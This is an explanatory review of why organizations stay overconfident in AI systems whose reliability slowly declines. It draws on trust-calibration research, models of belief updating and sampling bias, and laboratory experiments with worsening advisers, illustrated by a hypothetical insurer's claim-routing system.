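# Organizational overconfidence in AI systems whose performance gradually declines

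## What trust, reliance and gradual degradation mean

Organizational overconfidence in an AI system means that an organization believes the system is more reliable than it is. Sometimes this is true from the start because the buyer accepted the supplier's figures without checking them. Overconfidence can also develop around a system that once deserved the organization's confidence, as reliability falls, staff check less than they used to, and the organization's opinion stays the same. Reliability here means the share of outputs that are correct on the work the system actually receives. Degradation means a fall in that share from any cause.

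*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how trust and oversight should change with an AI system's behavior. Good performance raises trust and permits lighter oversight, while abnormal situations call for less trust and closer oversight. This adjustment depends on somebody recognizing that the situation has become abnormal, and a slow decline gives people few chances to notice.

Consider a hypothetical insurer that uses an AI system to route 1,000 claims a month either to immediate payment or to a human adjuster. At launch, the system routes 95% of claims correctly and misroutes 50 a month. Staff at first recheck 200 claims a month, but everyone is satisfied with the results, so the insurer cuts the rechecks to 20. The system's reliability then begins to fall by one percentage point a month. Ten months later, it is 85%, and the system misroutes 150 claims a month.

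### Trust and reliance

Much later work uses the definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic equipment. It defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or paying a claim that a system has approved. Lee and See link the two through a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

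Circumstances often affect whether people rely on a system, regardless of how much they trust it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. An adjuster with a long queue can think poorly of the sorting system and still follow it all afternoon.

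Overreliance is acting on a wrong output that the user should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Older literature calls them misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

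Because these definitions refer to the correctness of the output, overreliance can grow even when nobody changes how they act. If the insurer's staff accept every routing decision, they overrely 50 times a month at launch and 150 times a month after the decline. Their feelings about the system may well stay the same too.

Trust and reliance are hard to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily indicate whether people rely on the right outputs. Agreement with the AI is ambiguous too, since a person who agrees may have reached the same answer alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore had participants decide unaided, see the advice, then decide again. An office where the adjuster sees the system's choice first never collects that unaided answer, so no one can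 tell from its records whether the adjuster deferred to the system or would have made the same choice alone. Raees and Papangelis also found that most of the experiments score each interaction separately and leave largely unexplored how reliance develops over time.

### Calibrated trust and calibrated confidence scores

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They also draw three finer distinctions that matter when capability changes. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment. When it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. Functional specificity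 is whether people trust each function separately or the system as a whole. An insurer that judges its claims sorter only as a whole could miss a collapse in its handling of flood claims if floods are a small part of the work.

Calibration in this sense depends on how trust compares with the system's performance over time. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, notes that much research nonetheless records trust as one overall self-report. A staff survey that gives the sorting system four out of five has the same defect, because no one can tell whether that score is too high or too low without knowing the system's error rate.

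Machine-learning researchers also describe AI systems themselves as calibrated or overconfident. Many models can attach a probability to an answer, and those probabilities are calibrated if answers given at 80% turn out right 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points. The error depended heavily on difficulty. On the hardest version of a task about predicting age at death, the models stated 34.2% confidence where the true probability was 9.6%, while on easy tests they were underconfident. Users who rely on these scores to find doubtful answers therefore get the least help on hard tasks.

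The two kinds of calibration can fail separately. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. They scored both these estimates and the model's internal probabilities by how often a correct answer received a higher figure than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people about 0.6. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, so the figures are out of date, but the two kinds of calibration can still fail separately. An insurer could own a system with excellent confidence scores and still be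 badly mistaken about how often it errs.

### The gap and its movement

Let B(t) be the reliability that the organization believes the system to have at time t, and R(t) the reliability it actually has. The gap is

G(t) = B(t) − R(t).

A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. If R falls from 95% to 85% while the insurer's belief falls only from 95% to 93%, the gap grows from zero to eight percentage points, so the insurer has become overconfident even though its confidence in the system has fallen.

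The size of the gap between believed and actual reliability is separate from how the gap changes. If a system's reliability fell from 95% to 85% while an insurer's belief fell from 100% to 90%, the insurer would have been five points too confident throughout, yet its trust would have followed the decline exactly. Trust can also fall too far. One notorious misrouted claim might lower the insurer's belief to 70% while the system is still right 95% of the time. The gap would then be minus 25 points, and staff would spend time redoing correct work.

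In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that computes a gap of this form during use. It labels the user as over-trusting when the gap exceeds a set threshold, under-trusting when it falls below minus that threshold, and well calibrated in between. Neither quantity in the subtraction can be observed directly. The chatbot infers the user's trust mostly from which outputs the user accepts or rejects, with a smaller weight on self-ratings. Its figure for the system comes from an observer's annotations, which do not measure output quality. That figure starts from a general benchmark, with no evidence from the task at hand, and *CRiDiT* lists this among the design's faults. An organization also has to estimate R, using the outputs it checks, and an insurer that checks 20 claims a month has a poor estimate.

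Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibrating trust requires someone who can judge whether outputs are correct, and a stable standard to judge them by. Both exist for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the options and outcomes are known, but may be missing when a manager asks a chatbot about strategy. Claim sorting is close to a small-world problem, since the insurer can usually work out, with some effort, which route a claim should have taken. Even so, the standard may shift. Benk and Sokol note that an AI system may alter its users' beliefs and goals, and an adjuster who has seen thousands of the system's decisions might come to treat the way it usually sorts claims as the correct way.

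### Trust in an institution

An organization's trust shows in its arrangements, because its members may disagree and it has no attitude in the way a person does. The insurer's trust shows in how many adjusters it employs, what share of claims they recheck, whether a junior adjuster may overrule the system without a supervisor's approval, and whether anyone tests the product again before renewing the contract. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", and in an office this happens through budgets and job descriptions.

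*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) grades organizations on a five-level scale of human oversight, whose lowest level is accepting AI outputs without systematic review. Level 3, with a human in the loop, was the most common among the organizations its respondents described. In some of them an external rule required this oversight, in one case national defence law. When the law requires a reviewer, the reviewer's presence doesn't show how far the organization trusts the system or how closely the reviewer reads its outputs.

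Usage figures are even weaker evidence. Young (2026) observes in *Adoption Telemetry* that an employee who tries an AI assistant twice a week and one whose whole job now runs through it look identical on a usage dashboard. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts a user as active after one intentional action in 28 days. The rate at which staff override the system is a better measure, but it is also ambiguous. If the insurer's adjusters used to overrule 6% of routings and now overrule 1%, the system may have improved, or the adjusters may have stopped checking them.

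An organization's working arrangements also outlast the opinions that produced them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how repeated patterns of trust can influence who holds which roles and responsibilities, and so become part of an organization's structure. An insurer that has let most of its adjusters go cannot return to a 20% checking rate just by deciding to, so it may keep relying on the system after most of its staff have stopped trusting it.

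### How a deployed system gets worse

Suppose the insurer starts to sell cover for electric bicycles. Claims arrive of a kind that was rare in the system's training data, although the rule for routing any given claim has not changed. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of degradation in medical systems, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and right answers, P(Y|X), stays the same. They distinguish it from label shift, a change in how common each right answer is, as when an outbreak makes a rare disease common.

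If the insurer now decides that an adjuster must see every water-damage claim, the claims look the same as before, but the right answer for some of them changes. Guan and his co-authors call this concept shift, and give the example of a new clinical guideline that changes the diagnosis for the same patient data. Drift is the general name for changes over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answers. Drift need not do harm, since the system may handle electric bicycles well.

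Performance can also degrade without any drift in the claims or the rules. For example, a database of repair costs might stop responding for one region, and the software might fill the empty field with a zero. Guan and colleagues class missing data among the anomalies that cause sudden failure in single cases. But a data feed that breaks for only a small share of claims lowers average performance only slightly and can stay broken for months.

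A supplier can replace the model or change its settings and keep the product name. Guan and his co-authors cite a test in which researchers put the same radiology examination questions to GPT-4 twice, several months apart, and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may be ordinary randomness, and a different answer is not always worse. But a hospital that had validated the first set of answers could not assume that its validation held for the second. They also warn that tuning a model for one purpose, such as speed, can reduce its performance on another.

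The last cause is that users give the system harder work, which can lower its reliability even if the software stays the same. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, lists more ambitious tasks, growing trust and a better product among the likely reasons why experienced users give the agent more autonomy. Suppose the insurer's system routes 98% of simple claims correctly and 78% of complex ones. If 150 of the 1,000 monthly claims are complex, overall reliability is 95%. If encouraged managers raise that to 400 of the 1,000, reliability falls to 90%, but a test on last year's claims would not detect the drop.

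### Why a slow decline is hard to see

When a system goes down, work stops and everyone knows within the hour, without having to judge whether any output was right. A system in decline keeps producing outputs at the usual speed and in the usual form, and its errors are mostly of kinds staff have seen before, only more frequent. Staff may learn the ground truth, the correct answer for judging an output, late or never. For example, an insurance customer whose valid claim is delayed may complain months later, while one whose doubtful claim was paid at once has no reason to complain. Guan and his co-authors warn that a gradual decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

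Reduced checking makes this worse. In the insurer's monthly sample of 20 claims, staff should expect one error at launch and 1.2 after the first month of decline, too small a difference to notice. After the full ten months they should expect three. Even at that error rate, about one month in six would by chance produce a sample with no more than one error, which would look the same as a typical sample at launch. People who compare each month only with the one before never see the full ten-point fall, and they may come to regard the new error level as normal, a process that sociologists call the normalization of deviance.

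A gradual decline is less noticeable than an outage but can easily affect more claims. A two-day outage would delay fewer than 70 claims, and the insurer would probably meet to discuss it. Over its ten months of decline, the system misroutes 1,050 claims, 550 more than it would have at its original reliability.

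## Models of how trust lags behind falling reliability

An organization can overestimate a declining system without anyone being careless. If staff judge the system by its whole record, good early results keep their estimate of its reliability high long after it has got worse. Researchers have also modelled how people judge whether something has changed, how checking falls as trust rises, and how colleagues influence one another.

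### Averaging over a long record

Take a user who has seen a system succeed on 950 of its first 1,000 uses. Its reliability then drops from 95% to 85%. After 100 more uses, the record shows 1,035 successes in 1,100, so a user who averages everything puts reliability at 94.1%. After 1,000 more uses, the record shows 1,800 successes in 2,000, or 90%, and half the gap is still open. In general, n uses after the drop, the expected estimate in percent is

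85 + 10 × 1,000 / (1,000 + n).

The user's estimate comes within one point of the system's true reliability only after 9,000 uses of the worse system. A longer good record slows the correction further. After 10,000 good uses, the user would need 10,000 uses of the worse system to close half the gap.

If reliability never changed, averaging all the evidence would be the best way to estimate it. The standard Bayesian model of learning a success rate also averages, treating a person's initial belief as if it came from S earlier observations. One failure lowers a belief of 95% to 94.9% when S is 1,000, and to 86.4% when S is 10. A very experienced user therefore has good reason to react slowly, but only while the old observations still describe the system.

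The usual alternative is to give older results less weight. A user might give each new result a weight of 5%, so that the new estimate is 0.95 times the old one, plus 0.05 if the output was right. On average, this closes half the gap between the estimate and the system's true reliability in about 14 uses, and nine-tenths of it in 45. But a single error lowers an estimate of 95% to 90.25%, and two in a row lower it to 85.7%, close to the 85% that a real ten-point fall would produce. A system that is still 95% reliable makes two errors in a row about once every 420 uses.

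The table shows the tradeoff between speed and these false alarms for different weights. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate, which is roughly how far chance alone typically moves it.

| Weight on each new result | Uses needed to close half the gap | Chance variation at 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.3 points |
| 5% | 14 | 3.5 points |
| 1% | 69 | 1.5 points |
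| 0.2% | 347 | 0.7 points |
| Equal weight on everything, after 1,000 uses | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

No weight makes the estimate both adjust quickly and stay steady. But when reliability can change, a weight of 0.2% works better than a full average, because it gives an equally steady estimate and closes half the gap in about a third of the time (see the last two rows).

These figures count only uses whose outcome the user learns, and an office may learn very few. Suppose the insurer from the previous section rechecked 200 claims a month for five months while the system was 95% reliable, then 20 a month during the ten months of decline. It would have 1,000 rechecks from before the decline and only 200 from during it. Using all of them equally, it would estimate reliability at about 94% when the true figure was 85%. Giving each new recheck a 5% weight in a running average would bring the estimate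 within a point of the truth on average. But any single estimate would typically be off by nearly six points by chance, so a manager who saw 85% could not rule out 91%.

### Judging whether a system has changed

How much weight a user should give a new error depends on how often such systems change. A drop in reliability from 95% to 85% triples the error rate. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance of such a drop before each use, three consecutive errors from a system that was sound until then should leave the user only about 4% sure that it has got worse, compared with 69% if the chance is one in 20.

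In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) hypothesize that people react mainly to the signals they see and pay too little attention to the system that produces them, which they call system neglect. The relevant features of that system are how informative each signal is and how likely a change is. If people respond in much the same way regardless of these features, they will tend to underreact where signals are precise and change is common, and overreact where signals are noisy and change is rare.

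Massey and Wu tested this with computerized draws of coloured balls. Each sequence began with a bin of mostly red balls, and before each draw the computer could switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. The researchers varied the mix from 60/40 to 90/10 and the chance of a switch from about 2% to 20% per draw, and showed participants both figures throughout. In one experiment, 40 people saw the balls one at a time and after each one estimated the probability that the switch had happened. A second experiment, with 32 students, used sequences chosen so that the correct probability was nearly the same across conditions, to rule out random error as the explanation. In both experiments, the responses followed the predicted pattern.

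In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the blue bin became more likely than the red one. On average, they started when the probability of a switch to the blue bin was only 11% in the noisiest, most stable condition, but waited until it was 90% in the most precise, least stable condition.

The hypothesis is about relative reactions, so it doesn't predict whether people will react too little overall. Participants who stated probabilities adjusted them too little in 11 of 12 conditions, while those who predicted colours changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. Stated trust could therefore lag in situations where people are quick to change what they do.

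System neglect predicts relative overreaction when signals are noisy and change is rare. A single AI error is a noisy signal, and a well-tested system may change rarely, so system neglect explains why a user abandons a sound system after a morning of errors better than it explains why a user misses a slow decline. It is a better explanation for lag when a supplier changes its model often and the organization runs precise tests, because a bad test result then deserves a stronger response than people tend to give it.

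Practice only slightly improves people's judgments about whether a system has changed. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) showed each of 240 students 20 sequences of balls from a single system, and revealed after each sequence when the switch had happened. After two blue balls at the start, students should put the probability of a switch at 17% in one of the noisy, stable systems and above 90% in a precise, unstable one. Their tendency to give too little weight to such differences, called system neglect, weakened only modestly over the session, and they learned mostly where signals were precise. Office staff seldom get such complete feedback, so they probably learn less from experience alone.

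All these experiments used an abrupt switch between two known states, which is easier to define than a slow decline. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found a similar pattern when people forecast from a series of past values. The forecasters overreacted to forecast errors in relatively stable environments and underreacted in relatively unstable ones. These biases did more harm in the stable environments, so overreacting to noise can do more damage than reacting late.

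### Slow learning or no visible learning

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant that was 30% accurate on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to use the AI, learned whether it had been right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right next time. On average, their beliefs moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the Bayesian model, though such averages can hide very different behaviour.

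The same authors reanalysed these data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3% of the stated beliefs did not change after feedback. The slope relating actual to Bayesian updates was 0.494 across all rounds and 0.949 among the reports that changed, where 1 would mean a full response. The apparent general sluggishness came partly from combining many unchanged reports with a smaller number of nearly full responses.

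Employees' average trust in a system can hide differences that matter to an organization. If 100 employees should lower their estimate of the system's reliability from 95% to 85% and each moves halfway, they all end at 90%. If half move fully and half don't move, the average is still 90%, but 50 people trust the system as much as before. Sending everyone stronger evidence might suit the first case, but in the second the organization needs to find out why half its staff don't respond.

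An unchanged report doesn't prove that a belief stayed fixed. The participant may have changed their mind slightly and rounded to the same number, or grown tired of moving the slider. The 0.949 figure is also somewhat too favorable because it excludes occasions when reports didn't change. But a lack of anything to learn doesn't fully explain the unchanged reports. Participants who never changed a report received feedback that differed from their beliefs about as much as it did for other participants, and they finished each task less well calibrated, with an average error of 29.5 points compared with 21.1.

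Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs carried over between tasks. A person who ended one task with a belief ten points higher began the next with a belief about three points higher, although the assistant's accuracy differed greatly between tasks. This is the poor functional specificity that Lee and See describe. An insurer whose assistant writes excellent letters might therefore be slow to notice that its claim sorting has declined. But the experiment held accuracy constant within each task, so it measures how people learn about a steady system. Experiments with changing advisers test lag more directly.

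### Checking less as trust rises

The participants in these experiments received feedback whether or not they asked for it. In an office, people often learn whether an output was right only if they check it, and they check less when they trust the system more. Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some had reduced it without noticing at the time. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

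Suppose an insurer processes 1,000 claims with an AI system that gets 2% of them wrong. Staff check a random half of the claims and catch every error in that half. They find 10 errors and miss 10. Later the system gets 6% of 1,000 claims wrong, but staff now check only 15%. They find 9 errors and miss 51.

A manager who counts the errors staff find sees the count fall from 10 to 9 and may think the system has improved slightly, although five times as many errors now go undetected. The count depends on both the error rate and the checking rate, so a fall in checking can hide a rise in errors. Dividing the count by the number of checks reveals the decline, from 10 errors in 500 checks (2%) to 9 in 150 (6%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a system that was still wrong 2% of the time would produce nine or more errors in fewer than one in 200 samples of 150 checks.

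This comparison requires random checks. If staff check only claims that look suspicious, the error rate among checked claims will rise even if the system hasn't changed, and the manager may lose trust in it for no reason. Staff may also read claims less carefully as they come to trust the system, so they miss more errors and the measured rate is too low.

Cutting back on checks can be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking an AI's draft. The chance of finding an error rises with time but with diminishing returns, and a missed error costs time later. Let q be the draft's error rate, κ the average time needed to find an error that is there, R the time needed to repair it, and c the cost in minutes of missing it. Checking is worthwhile only when q exceeds

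q† = κ / (c − R),

and the best checking time is then κ ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. The threshold is then an error rate of about 0.85%.

Above the threshold, a worker who knows the AI's error rate lets the same share of drafts go out with an error, whatever that rate is. When the AI gets worse, the worker checks each draft for longer and quality stays the same. With Lijo's figures, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% should increase checking from 8.9 to 14.4 minutes per draft, and 0.85% of drafts would still go out with an error.

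If the worker still believes the error rate is 5%, checking stays at 8.9 minutes and 2.5% of drafts go out with an error. A worker who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is misses m times as many errors. The worker also looks more productive, finishing each draft 5.7 minutes sooner than a colleague who knows the true rate. But when the time lost to missed errors is included, each draft takes the organization 4.5 minutes longer. An organization that records working time but not later corrections would see only the time saved.

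In the same example, a worker who believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who believes it is ten times higher loses about 7. The model may understate the harm of distrust because it assumes that the worker always uses the AI and can only waste time checking it. A distrustful organization might stop using a good system altogether, and the calculation leaves out that loss.

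The exact formula depends on how checking time relates to detection, but in every case a worker who underestimates the error rate will check no more, and miss no fewer errors, than one who knows it. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that could check nine figures in each brief against company filings. When told that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. However, it tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the formula predicts gradual adjustment. The test also provides little direct evidence about people.

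### Biased samples and the hot stove effect

An average can be wrong even when everyone counts correctly, if the amount of checking depends on earlier results. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and many offices each check 20 outputs. Offices that find at most one error are satisfied and check only 5 more, while the rest are worried and check 80 more. About 39% of the offices will be satisfied, and their final estimates will average about 95%, because five more checks can do little to correct a lucky start. The worried offices' estimates will average about 89%. The average across all the offices is 91.5%, which is above the true rate.

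Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that if people take fewer further samples when early results are good, the mean of their samples will on average be too high, and that it will be too low if they take fewer when early results are bad. The bias disappears as samples accumulate, but this happens slowly in an office that has almost stopped checking.

In the older case, bad results reduce sampling. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. People avoid something after a bad experience with it, so they never find out if their low opinion was mistaken, whereas people with too high an opinion keep using it and discover their mistake. Distrust can therefore last even when people draw reasonable conclusions from everything they have seen.

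Suppose each new user tries a system five times and gives up if it makes two or more errors. If the system is right 90% of the time, about 8% of users will give up, having seen it succeed at most 60% of the time. Those who never return will keep that impression. The same can happen after a real decline. If a system's reliability falls to 70% and the supplier later restores it to 95%, users who left during the bad period don't see the improvement.

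This can happen even if people don't give up completely. In one of Denrell's examples, a learner takes two observations of something whose true average value is zero. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more, and if not, only one more. Early bad luck therefore affects the final average more than early good luck does, and 58.7% of learners finish with an average below zero. Learners who follow Bayes' rule avoid the bias on average, but in the standard case most of them still end up slightly too pessimistic.

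The direction of the bias depends on how people learn about an AI system's errors. If errors are obvious in use, as when code fails to run, distrust tends to last because distrustful users use the system less and see fewer results. Trust tends to last when errors are found only by checking, since trusting users check less and find fewer of them. This second case applies to an insurer that pays doubtful claims and hears no complaints. The insurer could reduce both biases by checking a fixed number of randomly chosen outputs each month, including outputs that staff had decided not to use.

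### When colleagues stop checking

These models treat each user separately, but people also notice what their colleagues do. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users, each of whom faced 100 tasks in turn. Users solved each task alone, accepted the AI's answer unchecked, or checked it. They were more likely to choose the option that seemed to offer the best result after allowing for effort. Checking revealed how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gave weaker evidence that was biased in the AI's favour.

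Ahana Biswas then made unchecked acceptance more attractive when a user's contacts had accepted answers unchecked in the previous round. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users checked 29% of the time without this social influence and 0.2% of the time at the highest level tested. The measure of overreliance, which weights each unchecked answer by how wrong it was, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The change was smooth, with no tipping point that an office might notice.

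When simulated users learned only from one another's experience with the AI, their opinions became more alike but overreliance hardly changed. The collapse came from users copying one another's behaviour. In the model, social influence makes acceptance more attractive without changing what users believe about the AI, so reliance can stay high among people who privately think the system is poor.

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, but not how common the mechanism is, because the strength of the social influence is an assumption and nobody has measured it in an office. Ahana Biswas describes the model's match with known behaviour as a check of plausibility, "not calibration to empirical magnitudes", so the fall from 29% to 0.2% does not predict what would happen in any workplace. The simulated AI's quality also stays constant, so the model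 explains only how an organization might stop checking before a decline. Measuring how long users take to notice a decline would require lowering the quality partway through a run.

The simulation also compared remedies, starting from a moderate level of social influence at which users checked 4% of the time. Making checks easier raised this only to 12%, because users still copied colleagues who didn't check. Letting users see when others checked raised it to 100%. But this result used a very strong setting, in which seeing everyone else check mattered as much to a user as getting a right answer instead of a wrong one. At weaker settings, checking recovered only partially.

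## Laboratory experiments with advisers that get worse

In a laboratory, researchers decide when an adviser gets worse and by how much, so they can compare people's trust with the adviser's true reliability throughout. Participants usually believe the advice comes from an AI or an automatic aid, but the advice is simulated.

### A decline in steps of ten points

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had 98 people judge whether pictures made of small squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49 and each picture stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds. An automatic aid gave its answer first. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% (no better than guessing) for 45 participants, in steps of ten points every 50 pictures, and rose from 50% to 100% for the other 53.

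The researchers presented the task as a soil survey. Before each step they told participants that they were moving to a new site, where the aid's accuracy might differ, but not whether it would be better or worse. Participants never learned whether the aid had been right. Every ten pictures they rated their trust in it from 0 to 100.

With the worsening aid, trust rose a little while the aid was still perfect and then fell after a delay. With the improving aid, trust fell throughout and did not recover even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes. These participants' answers became more accurate as the aid improved, so they were probably still following it on some pictures.

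Trust fell in both groups, which weakens the evidence that people in the first group tracked the aid's decline. Looking at 300 near-identical pictures might by itself have lowered trust in the aid. But trust changed differently in the two groups, and it rose in a second experiment, in which 49 people used an aid whose reliability increased from 70% to 100% by the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off, so long use does not always reduce trust.

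The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, suggests that people who start with a bad aid soon stop considering its recommendations and never find out that it has improved. This resembles the hot stove effect that Denrell and March described, except that these participants could not avoid the aid. They saw its answers for all 300 pictures but apparently stopped evaluating them.

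*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), by two members of the team and a third colleague, repeated the experiment with one change. Participants answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation, then answered again. The researchers recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, leaving out those who did little better than chance on their own. This time trust did not change in either group.

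Participants' behaviour changed slightly. When the aid contradicted their first answer, the rate at which they switched fell by about three percentage points per block with the worsening aid and rose by about two with the improving one. Neither trend was statistically clear on its own, but the difference between them was. Participants may have switched less without having a lower opinion of the aid, because a worse aid contradicts more correct first answers, and people who saw the picture clearly have good reason to keep theirs. Final accuracy also fell as the aid became less reliable, but it would have fallen even if participants had followed the aid as often as before.

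The same laboratory found that trust fell in one experiment and stayed flat in the next, although the adviser's performance declined in the same way in both. Holland and colleagues suggest that giving an answer first may change how people see the advice that follows. The participants also differed, since most of the first group were students and the second group came from a paid online platform.

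### Advice that worsens and then recovers

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested 131 people, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online. Some sorted invented geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Everyone first did their task alone. In a second session at least a day later, they judged 216 pictures with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 pictures, then 75%, 60% and 45% for one block each, then 90% again for the last three.

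Peters and Scharlau scored performance with d′, which measures how well someone tells two categories apart, with 0 meaning guessing. The average was 0.95 without advice. With advice, it was about 2.0 before the advice got worse, 1.3 to 1.4 during the decline, and 2.0 again afterwards. Participants must have kept using the advice after the bad period, or their scores would have dropped back towards 0.95. Their ratings of how much they used it also returned to the initial level. This helped them because the advice had recovered, but it also means that the bad period had little lasting effect on how cautiously they acted.

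Across the session, participants' answers matched 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice. The 45% figure overstates how often the AI misled them, because in about half of those cases the participant had already made the same mistake alone in the first session. When the AI contradicted a participant's earlier correct answer, the participant switched to the AI's wrong answer 35% of the time.

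Participants also rated their trust and distrust five times. The ratings showed no clear change after the first drop, from 90% to 75%. They had changed by the end of the 45% block, and they did not return to their earlier level when the advice improved.

The published article is inconsistent about the direction of that change. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but the discussion and conclusion state the opposite. In the statistical tables, the comparison between the third rating and the first two is positive for trust (0.17) and negative for distrust (−0.14). With the weights that Peters and Scharlau list, those signs agree with the abstract, although the mistake could equally be in the tables. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether people lose or gain trust in an adviser that gets worse.

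Its result on warnings does not depend on that contradiction. All participants heard that the AI was very good but would make some errors. One group also heard that people can often spot an AI's errors, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The warned group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, and gained slightly less from correct advice. The warning helped in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

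Peters and Scharlau compare their warning to the disclaimers on chatbots. They cite one study where a disclaimer shown before use did not change people's attitudes, and another where a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout reduced overreliance. Their own result counts against giving a single warning at the start, but leaves open whether repeated warnings work.

Ding and colleagues saw something similar with the chatbot that estimates its users' trust. It displayed a fixed reminder to verify the output whenever it classed a user as too trusting. When the reminder appeared alone, the chatbot's trust estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. The estimate also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 faults that observers deliberately introduced. The study had only 15 participants and was a test of the software. Some users may also have become warier without any change in the estimate.

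### A sudden collapse in chess advice

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a much larger and faster drop in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*. They asked 100 people to solve 30 chess puzzles with AI help. Participants chose a move alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the suggestions dropped abruptly from 80% correct to 20% correct after the twentieth puzzle.

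Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data. Participants' final moves were good 69.6% of the time in the ten puzzles before the drop, 20.8% in the next five, and 32.8% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not get comparably worse, so harder puzzles do not explain the decline. Liu does not report whether participants knew that the AI might change.

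The first figure after the drop is close to the AI's own 20%, which is consistent with most people still following it. The later rise suggests that some had begun to adjust within ten puzzles. But of the 48 participants who had done well enough before the drop for a fair comparison, only four (8.3%) got back to 90% of their earlier performance.

That recovery figure measures both how slowly people stop following bad advice and how much an organization loses when they have come to depend on good advice. The earlier performance included help from an AI that was right four times in five. Even a participant who spotted the collapse at once and ignored every later suggestion could return only to what they could do alone, which for a weak player might be far below 90% of the earlier level.

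### Automation complacency

Research on cockpits raised the problem of automation complacency well before AI advisers. Complacent people assume, without good reason, that an automatic system is working properly, and so watch it less closely.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared people supervising automation of constant reliability with people supervising automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures, but only when participants had other tasks to do at the same time. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether reliability was constant or variable.

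Their experiment measured whether people caught individual failures, not whether they noticed a falling average. It still suggests one reason a long good record is risky. A system that behaves the same way for months resembles the constant condition, and office staff who oversee an AI system nearly always have other work.

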